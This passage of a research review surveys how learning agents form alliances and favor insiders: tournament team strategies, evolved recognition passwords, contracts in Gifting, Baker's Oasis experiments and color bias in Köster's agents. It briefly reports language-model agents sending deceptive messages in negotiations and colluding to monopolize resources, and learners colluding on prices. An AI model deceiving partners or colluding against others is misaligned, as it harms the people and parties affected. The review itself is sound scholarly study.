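Slany and Kienreich object that the number of programs decided the result. A program that sacrifices itself gives its leader 5 points a round, or 1,000 over a match, but gives an outsider only about 200 over a match. They calculated that 100 more such programs would have raised their own leader from 96,291 points to 196,291, and the Southampton winner only to 137,057. The organizers had admitted one of the more than 10,000 programs they submitted.

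This is a fair criticism of the 2004 result, since enough helpers can lift almost any leader to first place. But a team with well under half the field can also win. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues with 10 percent noise, a team of three among 21 programs produced the winner 86 percent of the time. Its leader relied on tit-for-tat against outsiders, a strategy that finished only sixth of 18 when no team took part. In 2005 the organizers limited each institution to 20 programs, and more entrants brought teams. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise. Southampton won the noisy league by 5 percent with a 15-move code that could correct three errors. Reliable recognition therefore seems to have decided the outcome once teams were of similar size.

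Cosma Shalizi raised a different objection in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004). A program that recognized its leader and then defected on it would score higher than one that sacrificed itself. If scores determined which programs reproduced, the self-sacrificing programs would die out and the leaders would lose their advantage. Helpers in a tag population are vulnerable to the same kind of defection.

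Rogers and colleagues simulated a tournament over many generations, and a team of five still won 94 percent of the time. With noise, even the ordinary members outscored every outsider because they cooperated reliably with one another. But new strategies could not arise in this simulation, so it never included the disloyal program that Shalizi described. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, kept the helpers from dying out by giving each leader a 70 percent chance per generation of becoming a helper. Their team started with 20 percent of the cells on a grid and displaced tit-for-tat and several other strategies. In both studies, the designers rather than the game kept the programs loyal.

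### Passwords that nobody wrote

The Southampton researchers hand-coded the password their programs used to recognize teammates and the rules for favoring them. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that training can also produce a password and defection against players that lack it, but it did not produce programs that sacrifice their own scores to help a leader.

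Knight and colleagues used a Moran process, a model of how a strategy spreads through a population of fixed size. At each step, all individuals play one another in 200-round matches. A copy of one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, then replaces another chosen at random. This continues until only one strategy remains. The researchers ran the process 1,000 times for each starting mix of every pair among 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14 individuals.

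Three of the strategies, TF1, TF2 and TF3, were finite state machines that the researchers had trained for this process. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. An evolutionary algorithm altered the machines at random and kept the ones most likely to take over a population. Each population began as half copies of the machine and half copies of one of 150 opponents. The machines therefore played against both their own copies and outsiders in training, although the outsiders did not learn.

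TF1 learned to open with C C D. It cooperates with an opponent that opens the same way, as long as that opponent keeps cooperating. Only one other strategy in the study established cooperation with it, after about 20 rounds. TF2 opens with C D D against copies of itself and then cooperates with them, but it defects against nearly all other strategies. TF3 has no identifying opening and will cooperate with any strategy, but it tolerates only a few defections.

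These openings include a defection because a purely cooperative opening could not distinguish a copy from the many other strategies that begin by cooperating. Defecting loses points, however, and some opponents punish a defection in the first round especially harshly. A single defection after the first round therefore gives copies a way to recognize each other that loses few points.

The table shows how the trained machines ranked among the 164 strategies in populations of 14. Resisting means surviving the arrival of one outsider, and invading means starting as a single individual and taking over the population. Researchers had earlier trained the machine Evolved FSM 16 for a high total score in tournaments.

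| Strategy | Training goal | Password | Rank at resisting | Rank at invading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | Take over the population | C C D | 2 | 46 |
| TF2 | Take over the population | C D D | 3 | 30 |
| TF3 | Take over, with 1 percent noise | None | 13 | 16 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | High total score | None | Below 16 | 1 |

TF1 kept a lone outsider from taking over 99.7 percent of the time on average, and TF3 did so 95.9 percent of the time. If the outsider had scored the same as everyone else, the figure would have been 13/14, or 92.9 percent. A hand-written strategy with the password C D (cooperate, then defect) ranked first.

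Passwords help programs resist invaders but do not help them invade. If 13 programs with a password meet one tit-for-tat program, then, ignoring the opening moves, each of the 13 earns 3 points a round from each of its 12 copies and 1 from the outsider, for a total of 37. The outsider earns 1 point from each of the 13, so it is about a third as likely as any one of them to reproduce. If the 13 had cooperated with everyone, all 14 programs would have earned 39 points and had an equal chance of reproducing. When a single program with a password meets 13 tit-for-tat programs, it earns 13 points while each of them earns 37, and it usually disappears.

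The programs defect on outsiders because the training goal rewards it. Defecting on a cooperative outsider lowers a program's own score, but in a population full of its copies it lowers the outsider's score far more, and relative scores determine which strategy spreads. The boys in Tajfel's experiments similarly accepted less money for their own group in order to beat the other group, but in the programs selection alone produced the behavior.

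Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies to score as high as possible against a collection of more than 170 opponents. Some were finite state machines, others lookup tables or small neural networks. In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, these trained strategies took the first 11 places. The best of them never defected first, cooperated with other successful strategies, and quickly retaliated against those that defected.

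TF1 and TF2, which also took part, outscored their opponents in an average of 136 and 138 of their 175 matches, but neither finished among the top 15 by total score. The top scorers won no more than 60 matches in any tournament. A program can win a match and still score few points. In the Southampton example, an ordinary member beats tit-for-tat by 214 points to 209, while two tit-for-tat programs draw with 600 each.

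Meeting many different opponents did not prevent favoritism in TF1 and TF2, which trained against 150 opponents from the same library and still learned to exclude nearly all of them. Their training goal was different, and Knight and colleagues also attribute the passwords to the goal, since finite state machines trained for total score did not develop any. The opponents may still have mattered, because several in Harper and colleagues' collection punish early defections severely, which teaches a program not to defect first.

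The evidence for passwords comes from only two machines. The third, TF3, was trained for the same goal but with noise, a smaller population and fewer internal states, any of which could explain why it has no password. Noise is a plausible cause because it corrupts short signals, but the Southampton code shows that a longer password can survive much more noise. The training also differs importantly from ordinary self-play because it rewarded a machine for the spread of its copies.

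### Cooperating only with similar policies

Learners that care only about their own reward can still have a reason to favor copies of themselves if they can see how similar another agent is to them. In the threshold game from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, an agent cooperates if the distance between the two agents' thresholds, plus a random amount between 0 and 1, is no greater than its own threshold. In the earlier example, where cooperating gave the partner 3 points and defecting gave the defector 1, it was an equilibrium for both agents to use a threshold of 1. The same reasoning shows which other combinations of thresholds and payoffs produce an equilibrium.

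Suppose cooperating gives the partner G points, and both agents have the same threshold, somewhere between 0 and 1. An agent that lowers its threshold by a small amount d gains 2d points from defecting more often, but loses dG because its partner also defects more often. Lowering the threshold therefore does not pay if

G ≥ 2.

An agent does not gain by raising its threshold either. The observed difference grows by as much as the threshold, so the agent behaves as before while its partner defects more often. Any two equal thresholds in this range are thus an equilibrium, including low ones at which the agents rarely cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the number that the agents observe does not depend on their policies.

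*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* trained neural networks on a more complex version of the game. Each agent's move is a mathematical function, and the closer it is to a particular target, the more the agent cooperates. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect. All 26 runs without pretraining ended near mutual defection, with an average score of about −5.3. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that does not yet respond to similarity, so neither network could improve its score by starting to cooperate.

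Of the 28 runs with pretraining, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average over all 28 was about −2.8. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but less once they began adapting to each other. So pretraining introduced the favoritism, which partly survived because each network then had an incentive to keep it.

The pretrained networks moved gradually toward defection as the difference grew. An agent can therefore exploit its partner for being different, even if that partner is more cooperative. In the threshold game with G = 3, if one agent has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 2, the observed difference is always between 1 and 2. The more tolerant agent therefore always cooperates and earns 0 points, while the other practically never cooperates and earns 4.

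Whether a human would count as different depends on how the agents measure similarity. The experiments compared the outputs of the two policies, so a human who made the same choices would count as similar. The paper also suggests that agents might cooperate after learning that they were trained in similar ways, a condition a human could not meet by playing differently.

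## Two learners allied against a third: Gifting, Prisoner's Buddy and Oasis

The Southampton programs were loyal because their designers wrote them that way. An agent that learns from its own reward has to find allies by itself, and an ally may do better by betraying it. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI each tested whether two such agents would join forces against a third. In both projects, ordinary reinforcement learning produced no lasting alliances, which appeared only after the researchers added something to the game or the training.

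### A dilemma inside a zero-sum game

Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma between two players in a larger zero-sum game, given what the other players are doing. The game Matching contains one, because two players must act together to gain at the third's expense.

Their figure of 54 percent comes from variants of Matching with different payoffs. Each player picks 0 or 1. The only player to pick 1 gets p, and the only player to pick 0 gets q. The other two split the rest of the point equally. Hughes and colleagues drew p and q at random between 0 and 1 for each of 1,000 games. They then made one player "stubborn," so that it picked 0 with a fixed probability, and tried eleven probabilities from 0 to 1. A game counted toward the 54 percent if at least one of these probabilities put the other two players in a social dilemma.

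A short calculation gives almost the same result. Suppose the stubborn player always picks 0. If the other two both pick 0, each gets 1/3, and if both pick 1, each gets (1 − q)/2. If only one of them picks 1, it gets p and the other gets (1 − p)/2. These payoffs form a social dilemma if p and q are both below a third or both above a third, and no other behavior by the stubborn player adds to the list. The expected share of games is therefore

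1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9 ≈ 56 percent.

When p and q are both low, the odd one out does badly, and fear keeps the other two from allying. These dilemmas are strict, meaning mutual cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other. They make up a ninth of all games, close to the 12 percent that Hughes and colleagues classed as strict. When p and q are both high, the odd one out does well, and greed keeps the other two from allying.

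Odd One Out is the extreme case of greed. A player that differs from the other two takes the whole point. Suppose again that one stubborn player always picks 0. If both learners copy it, everyone gets a third of a point. If only one copies, the other learner wins, and if neither copies, the stubborn player wins. A learner therefore never scores less by refusing to copy, whatever its partner does. In simulations, both learners drifted toward never copying, which left them with nothing and gave the stubborn player every point. If each had copied at random three quarters of the time, each would have averaged 3/8 of a point. Failing to ally does less harm in Matching, where it lowers each learner's score by only a sixth of a point.

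### Gifting

Hughes and colleagues then tested a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own color. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. After 15 turns, no player has any chips of its own color left, and the player with the most chips wins one point. Players that tie for first split the point.

If everyone discards, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. Two players, say Alice and Bob, can do better by giving each other all their chips. They then finish with five chips each while the third player, Eve, has none, so Alice and Bob get 1/2 each and Eve gets nothing. Eve cannot prevent this, because a player can get chips only from others.

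But Alice can also accept Bob's chips and give none back. Her incentive to do this is clearest when each player has one chip left to play, nobody has received a chip, and Eve is going to discard. Alice's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Bob gives to Alice | Bob discards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to Bob | 1/2 | 0 |
| Alice discards | 1 | 1/3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and having more chips does not remove it. If Bob has given Alice five chips and Alice has given Bob four, Alice can discard its last chip and win five to four. If Bob expects this, it has no reason to give its own last chip, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier chip. When everyone discards, no player can gain by acting differently on its own.

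Three independent learners settled into this three-way draw. Each had its own neural network with a memory of earlier turns, and Hughes and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds. The learners gave some chips away while their moves were still mostly random, but soon discarded nearly all their chips. A gift made early in training helps a rival and brings nothing in return, because the rival has not yet learned to reciprocate.

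Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a bot that copied the first learner's moves and so returned every gift. The first learner began to give, and the two shared the point. The remaining learner got nothing, and its moves eventually became random because none of them affected its reward. A learner could therefore benefit from a partner that already reciprocated, but three learners together could not develop reciprocation.

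### Promises that a program enforces

Contracts can replace the reciprocating partner. In the version with contracts, each player can make an offer on every turn that names a partner, an action for that partner and an action the player promises to take. If two players' offers match, the program blocks their other moves, so both have to do what they promised. The agents learn what to offer the same way they learn how to move, from the points they win.

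Hughes and colleagues first trained two agents that could sign contracts alongside a third that could not. The two signers consistently drew with each other and left the third with nothing. They excluded it because it could not make a commitment, and they had no other reason to prefer each other. When all three could sign, they competed to be one of the two allies. Their rewards fluctuated during training, while the number of contracts rose and the number of discarded chips fell. In 50 games after training, players that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

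Agents cannot betray each other under a binding contract, so Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that an agent could break. An agent had six time steps to do what it had promised and lost a point if it failed. In the example with one chip each, Alice would then earn 1 − 1 = 0 by cheating and 1/2 by keeping its promise.

However, the penalty can teach agents to stop signing contracts before they learn to keep them, because agents that move at random break many of the contracts they sign. Hughes and colleagues solved this by regularly choosing a random contract during training and making both agents offer it with a probability of at least one half. The agents first signed contracts to discard, which changed nothing, and later discovered contracts to exchange chips. Two agents then typically took 1/2 each and the third got nothing. They gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts,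 probably because agents still broke some of their contracts.

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the enforcement, and Hughes and colleagues list its spontaneous emergence as an open question. Their contracts also covered only single moves by two players, while the number of possible alliances grows exponentially with the number of players. Other work also gives agents a built-in way to reach agreement. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of research at DeepMind, describes agents that learned to negotiate teams and divide the gains roughly according to each member's bargaining power. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate the terms themselves, in forms ranging from formal notation to ordinary language.

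### Training with randomly shared rewards

Contracts over single moves are hard to apply when cooperation takes a long series of actions. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, kept the game's rules but changed the rewards during training. In every training game, a program randomly chooses which agents share rewards, and each agent receives only imprecise information about the choice.

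The program first divides the agents into groups, with every combination of group sizes equally likely. Three agents can form one group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents, so a third of their training games set a pair against a single agent. Five agents have seven possible combinations, three of which include at least one pair.

The program then sets how much each agent's training reward depends on the other members of its group. For each agent, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every member of the group, including the agent itself, and scales the numbers to add up to 1. If Alice and Bob are in one group and Eve is alone, the result might look like this, with one row for each agent.

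| | Weight on Alice's points | Weight on Bob's points | Weight on Eve's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If T is this matrix and r(j) is the number of points that agent j earns in the game, agent i learns from the reward

T(i, 1) × r(1) + T(i, 2) × r(2) + T(i, 3) × r(3).

Suppose Alice defects on Bob and earns 4 points while Bob loses 2. Alice's training reward is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, and Bob's is 0.60 × 4 − 0.40 × 2 = 1.6. Bob's reward gives more weight to Alice's points than to Bob's own. In the inclusive reward of Rosseau and colleagues, by contrast, the similarity between two agents determines how much each counts in the other's reward.

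Each agent gets its own copy of the matrix with random noise added to every entry, and is told how noisy each entry is. The program draws these noise levels separately for every agent and every entry, from zero up to a maximum, σmax. Alice may therefore know its relationship with Bob accurately while Bob knows almost nothing about it. In that case Bob can learn most from Alice's behavior, since Alice is more likely to cooperate if the two share rewards. Baker expected this to teach agents to respond to what others do.

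For the test, Baker removed both additions, so the agents played the original game. Each agent was rewarded only for its own points. The reward matrix had 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the agents received it without noise.

Baker first tried the method on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players got 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got −2. Agents trained with selfish rewards always defected. Agents trained with the new method cooperated with each other and learned the reciprocity that was missing in Gifting, defecting more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

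Uncertainty alone did not produce this result. When both agents received identical noisy information, they converged on defection. When each received a different noisy copy at the same noise level, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a program that always defected. Matches against earlier versions of the policy made reciprocity much more stable. Without noise, reciprocity never emerged when members of a group had almost equal shares in one another's points.

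In a three-agent version, two agents played at a time while the third watched. Agents learned to treat a newcomer according to how it had treated others, but selfish agents and those trained without uncertainty never did. In a harder test, an agent first built up a record of cooperation with one partner, then met that partner again along with a constant defector. In some runs it cooperated up to 60 percent more with its old partner than with the defector, but it did not do so reliably. An agent can thus favor a partner because of their record, even when no tag marks that partner as an insider.

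### Prisoner's Buddy

In Baker's next game, Prisoner's Buddy, the agents find their own partners. In each round, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. If two agents choose each other, both get 2 points. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gets 1. Sitting out earns nothing in itself.

Suppose Alice and Bob have been choosing each other, and Eve wants to take Bob's place. If Alice and Eve choose each other while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 3 points, 2 from the new pair and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, compared with 2 in the old pair. Eve goes from 0 to 2, and Bob falls from 2 to −2. Baker describes this as the game's prisoner's dilemma, but Alice's temptation to switch is weaker than it looks. The table gives Alice's points when Bob chooses her.

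| Alice's choice | Eve sits out | Eve chooses Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 2 | 3 |
| Eve | −1 | 3 |
| Nobody | 1 | 2 |

If Eve is already choosing Alice, Alice gets 3 points whether it deserts Bob or stays, because staying earns it 1 point from Eve's unreturned choice. If Eve is not choosing Alice, Alice scores 3 points less by deserting Bob than by staying. So Alice can never gain in a single round by changing only its own choice. Deserting gives Alice a higher score only compared with a round in which Eve doesn't choose it, and that gain requires Alice and Eve to switch to each other at the same time.

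Finding a partner in the first place is harder. If Bob chooses Alice, she gets 2 points for choosing him back and 1 for sitting out. If Bob does not choose her, she loses 2 points by choosing him. Alice therefore gains on average from choosing Bob only if the chance that he chooses her is above two thirds. When all five agents choose at random, that chance is one in four, and making a choice lowers an agent's score by an average of 1.25 points compared with sitting out. Agents that begin with random choices can be expected to learn to sit out. This fits Baker's finding that agents with selfish rewards formed no teams and ended with an average of 0 points.

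Agents trained with randomly shared rewards split into pairs in the selfish test, and many pairs lasted for nearly the whole game. Five agents can form at most two pairs, so one is always left over. If it sits out, it earns nothing, and the average for all five is 8/5 = 1.6 points. The pairs exclude the fifth agent but don't exploit it, since they would earn just as much without it.

Greater uncertainty in training made the pairs more stable. Baker found that dividing the agents into groups did too, compared with training in which every agent had some share in every other agent's points. Between rounds, the agents also had four unscored steps to show whom they meant to choose. This let them settle on partners without risking the 2-point loss, so the game is easier than its payoffs alone would make it.

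### Oasis

In Oasis, an alliance requires many coordinated actions. Three agents move simulated bodies around an arena with one food source. Each agent gets 1 point for every step it stays alive. If it dies, it loses 100 points and spends 100 steps at the edge of the arena without reward before it can return.

An agent has at most 20 units of health and loses 1 unit per step. The food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, depending on the game, and agents that eat at the same time share it, so it can keep only two agents alive indefinitely. On each step an agent can eat, attack or do neither. An attack takes 5 units of health from a nearby target. One attacker needs four steps to kill an agent that is at full health and not eating, while two attackers need two steps.

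Two agents can therefore do well by driving the third from the food. But if Alice and Bob fight Eve, and Eve wounds Bob before dying, Alice might do better in the short run to turn on Bob and share the food with Eve, who returns in full health. If alliances shift after every fight, however, Alice may be the next victim.

Baker measured how many agents died in each game and how the deaths were distributed. Among agents trained with selfish rewards, the agent that died most often accounted for only slightly more than a third of the deaths, so no stable pair had formed. Agents trained with randomly shared rewards died less often and earned more, and their deaths were less evenly spread. When their training included uncertainty of up to σmax = 1, a single agent accounted for as many as 90 percent of the deaths in a game. Agents trained with shared rewards but no uncertainty showed weaker signs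 of an alliance.

The deaths are indirect evidence because they do not show who attacked whom. An agent that dies also returns at the edge of the arena, which could make it more likely to die again. But the selfish agents faced the same rule and died about equally often, so the rule alone cannot explain the difference. Baker's reading, that two agents usually held the food against the third, is the most plausible.

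All three agents in Oasis use the same policy, so the two allies are shutting out a copy of themselves. Having trained together does not protect an agent from being excluded. Which agents ally depends on what happens in each game, whereas Southampton's programs recognized teammates by a password that was the same in every match.

The alliances were imperfect. When Baker trained agents in fixed teams of two against one, the pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than agents that had to form their own alliances. Learning was also slow. A thousand training iterations in Oasis took about 3.8 million games, and the experiment ran for about half a day on eight graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors.

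Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary and says the method is no "silver bullet." The experiments involved at most five agents, and with more agents it becomes much harder to work out whose actions led to a reward. In two other games, about harvesting apples and cleaning a river, randomly shared rewards were enough to produce cooperation and the uncertainty made no difference. Baker also warns that agents which learn when to defect are harder to make safe than agents that always cooperate.

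It is also unclear whether the alliances would last if the agents kept learning. They were tested with selfish rewards, but had learned their behavior in games where they often shared rewards. Baker does not report what happens when trained agents continue to learn with selfish rewards alone. The networks in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* cooperated less in that situation. In Prisoner's Buddy, existing pairs would probably survive, since neither partner can gain by leaving alone. Alliances in Oasis are much less certain to last, since an agent can profit by turning on a wounded ally.

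### Cooperation among selfish learners

In both projects, competition gave the agents a reason to ally, but those trained on selfish rewards alone never learned to, because two agents had to trust each other before either could gain anything. Hughes and colleagues solved this problem with enforcement, and Baker with a period of shared interests. Neither project shows that selfish learners can never form an alliance, because the baselines covered only a few games and training methods.

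Later work shows that selfish learners can cooperate in pairs. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two copies of a simple learning program can learn to cooperate, a result that also matters for sellers who set prices by algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got neural networks to cooperate in the same game by varying their partners. Each network played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a randomly generated strategy. It was not told which kind of partner it had, and its only reward was its own score.

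Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to a chain of three effects. Because partners vary, a network learns to work out during a game how its partner plays and adjust. This leaves it open to extortion. When the researchers froze such a network and trained a second one against it, the second network learned to steer it into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the points. But when two extorters trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating more. Networks that met only other learners, or were told from the start whom they were facing, ended up defecting.

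Hughes and colleagues used advantage actor-critic in Gifting, and it is also one of the two learning algorithms in this experiment. The algorithm alone therefore does not explain why the learners in Gifting failed to ally. The lack of varied partners probably partly explains it, though Gifting is also much shorter, with five turns for each player. Nobody has yet shown that varied partners are enough for two learners to ally when there is a third player to exclude. Unlike in a two-player game, that third player could offer either ally a better deal.

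Selfish learners can also shut out bad partners if they get to choose whom they play with. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), reinforcement learners picked partners for the prisoner's dilemma based on their neighbors' recent moves. Cooperators came to choose one another, defectors received few invitations, and mutual cooperation spread. It spread more slowly when the agents saw the last five or ten moves instead of only the last one. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyzes the same mechanism mathematically. Choosing partners changes whom an agent is likely to meet, and therefore which behavior earns the most.

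When the agents also saw who their neighbors were, cooperation did not become widespread, even though they could still choose partners. Each defector played only with the partner it had picked and so had just one opponent to learn about, while cooperators were picked by many agents and had to learn how to treat them all. Weis and colleagues likewise found that learners defect when they know whom they are facing. In both cases, cooperation depended on agents judging one another by behavior.

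In the partner-choice experiment, the outsiders are agents that defect, and any of them could join by cooperating. But in Gifting and Oasis, the third player is excluded even if it is willing to cooperate, because there is room for only two.

### Direct tests with more players

So Long Sucker is a four-player game invented by the mathematicians and economists Hausner, Nash, Shapley and Shubik. Winning requires both alliances and betrayal, so the game seems ideal for testing alliances that nobody enforces. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents on it by self-play, without negotiation. After 10,000 games the agents reached about half of the maximum reward, still made occasional illegal moves, and had trouble with coalitions. But the training reward depended on making legal moves and finishing quickly, so agents got no extra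 reward for an alliance that won the game. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether competition leads to alliances.

Other researchers still assign the alliances themselves. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) studies how to detect coalitions from the internal activity of neural networks. The designers divide twelve agents into three groups of four by linking their rewards, then move two agents to different groups partway through training. Knowing the correct groups is useful for testing a detector, but the agents never have to find an ally.

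Language models can describe alliances before they play any games because they have read about them, but some researchers have trained them further on games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three games whose rules divide players into secret teams. The model first learned to imitate the winning moves of stronger models, then was trained by reinforcement learning with victory as the main reward. Its win rate against a larger model rose from 33 to 81 percent, and it became better at coordinating votes with teammates.

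The researchers also measured the model's strength in other games from He, Zhou and Sap (2026), *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games. Two of these, Survivor and Dead Last, let players form their own alliances. The model's ratings in that category did not change significantly. Learning to win with an assigned team did not measurably improve its ability to find allies, although it had not trained on games of that kind.

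Without such training, language models still form alliances that nobody enforces. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game in which four players have secret goals and can negotiate in private, but only one can win. The agents kept 70 percent of their agreements and sent deceptive messages in 20 percent of their negotiations. Allies helped agents win, as an agent's win rate fell from 22.2 percent to 16.7 percent when its instructions limited it to a single partner, and to 12.3 percent when it could not negotiate.

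*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a competition for a limited number of cheap hours. Two language-model agents tended to monopolize the hours together when they could guarantee each other at no cost. One explained its guarantee as "Creating an ally," and the other returned the favor to strengthen the alliance. In other runs, the first agent expected no profit from the guarantee and gave it to unsettle its competitors. The agents' stated reasons suggest that the same act can be meant to gain with a partner or to harm a rival.

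O'Neill and colleagues also ran 82 games in which one human faced three language-model agents. The humans won 41.5 percent of these games, while agents that started from the same positions against other agents won 22 percent. If the agents had allied effectively against the human, the human should have won less than a quarter of the time.

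## Agents that choose partners by color

Köster and colleagues studied agents that belonged to visible groups from the start, unlike those in Oasis, whose alliances formed during play. No agent in their game gained by excluding another, yet the agents came to prefer partners of their own color. This bias had to come from experience, because the agents had not inherited it, as agents in a tag population can, or grown up among social groups, as Tajfel's schoolboys had.

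### Red and blue agents in a matching game

The sixteen agents, eight red and eight blue, play eight at a time on a two-dimensional map where red, green and blue resources keep appearing. An agent that walks over a resource adds it to its inventory and starts wearing a headband, which shows the others that it is ready to interact. If it then uses its short-range beam to hit another agent wearing a headband, both receive a reward. They freeze for 16 time steps, disappear for another 50, and return at one of the starting points.

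To work out the reward, the game multiplies the two agents' amounts of each resource and adds the results. If one agent has collected 4 red and 1 green and the other has 3 red and 2 blue, their reward is proportional to

4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 12.

A partner carrying only blue resources would have earned the first agent no points. Agents therefore score higher when they collect the same resources as others, but their own colors don't affect the score. Both partners benefit from a good match, and their reward takes no points from anyone else. Because the game rewards coordination, the bias did not come from competition.

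Each agent sees an image of 88 by 88 pixels, which covers 11 by 11 squares of the map, and chooses among eight actions.

Köster and colleagues controlled how often the groups met by running the game on two servers and varying the mix of players on one of them. On the in-group server, all eight players have the same color. On the mixed server, the ratio between the two groups was fixed within each training run and ranged from 8:0 to 4:4 across runs. Either color can be the majority. Each agent plays about half of its games on each server.

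| Ratio on the mixed server | Outsiders among an agent's fellow players, both servers combined |
|---|---|
| 8:0 | 0% |
| 7:1 | 12.5% |
| 6:2 | 21% |
| 5:3 | 27% |
| 4:4 | 29% |

Even at 4:4, then, an agent met its own color about two and a half times as often as the other.

In five training runs at 6:2, agents interacted with their own color more often than they would have under random pairing. Even the two agents in the minority sought each other out. But these counts depend on what both partners do, so Köster and colleagues also used the test in which a frozen copy of an agent chose between a motionless red partner and a motionless blue one. They ran it every 5 million training steps in a small arena with resources. Both partners wore headbands, and their positions changed at random from test to test. The test ended when the copy interacted with one of them or after 1,000 steps. A copy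 that ignored color would pick each about half the time, but both red and blue agents tended to pick the partner of their own color.

### Why the bias appeared and then faded

The bias was strongest in agents that, like those trained by pure self-play, never met outsiders. These agents had often received rewards with partners of their own color but never with partners of the other. Agents with any contact also developed a bias, but it declined during training and was smaller overall the more outsiders they met.

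The bias declined even though the mix of partners never changed. At 6:2, about 79 percent of an agent's fellow players had its own color throughout training. A simplified learner shows how a constant imbalance can cause a temporary bias. Suppose it estimates the value of approaching each color. Both estimates start at 0, both true values are 1, and each interaction with a player of one color moves that color's estimate 5 percent of the remaining distance toward 1.

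| Interactions with own color | Interactions with other color | Estimate for own color | Estimate for other color | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 44 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 110 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 220 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The estimate for the learner's own color rises quickly but cannot exceed 1, and the other estimate slowly catches up. The neural networks in the experiment are much more complicated, but their bias followed a similar course. Köster and colleagues found that agents took longer to unlearn the bias than to learn it.

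On this account, an agent can favor its own color without knowing what color it is. A red agent prefers red partners because it has earned most of its rewards with them, and a red agent trained among blue ones should prefer blue. The bias is therefore an inference from limited experience, and it looks like loyalty only because each agent trained mostly with its own group.

The bias also shrank when Köster and colleagues replaced red and blue with two shades of purple, and it shrank further when the shades were closer. One would expect this if the network applies what it has learned about one color to similar colors. An agent would then learn more about outsiders from its experience with insiders when the two groups look more alike.

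Two further maps changed the kind of contact. On one, a wall separated the groups on the mixed server, so agents could see the other color but never interact with it. Their bias was very strong. Seeing outsiders did not lead agents to favor them, although people often come to like things simply by seeing them more. Agents may even have learned to ignore the other color, because moving toward an agent behind a wall wastes time.

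The other map had eight separate cells. Seven each had starting points for one red and one blue agent, so an agent there could interact only with an outsider or with nobody. The eighth had two starting points for each color. With this map the bias disappeared, except in the 8:0 condition, where the groups never met. The bias did not reverse, perhaps because agents on the in-group server could still meet in the eighth cell.

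Conventions shared within each group could explain some of these results. If red agents had settled on collecting green resources and blue agents on collecting red ones, agents would match better with their own group. Contact would then reduce the bias by making the two conventions more alike. To separate this explanation from familiarity, Köster and colleagues designed a version with only one resource color in each game, so the groups could not settle on different colors. They attribute the bias to familiarity.

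The statistical evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of agents, because agents in the same run learn from playing one another and so are not independent cases. The researchers did one training run at each level of contact, except 6:2, which they repeated four times. But bias also fell as contact increased when they repeated the whole series with other shades, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

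### When a learner can avoid outsiders

The agents could not avoid outsiders for good, because the game kept placing them together. A learner that chooses its own partners may never get the contact that would correct its estimates. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, simulated a learner that picks a partner from one of four groups in each of 40 rounds. Partners from every group help 90 percent of the time, but the learner does not know this. Its estimate for a group is

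(times helped + 1) / (times asked + 2).

All four estimates start at 1/2. If the learner asks someone from the first group for help and gets it, its estimate for that group rises to 2/3, and a second success raises it to 3/4. The other three estimates stay at 1/2 because the learner has not tried those groups. The learner chooses each group with the probability that the group is the best one, given its experience so far. This standard method for balancing exploration against reward usually led the learner to interact mostly with one group and underrate the others. Its estimates were more accurate when it picked groups at random.

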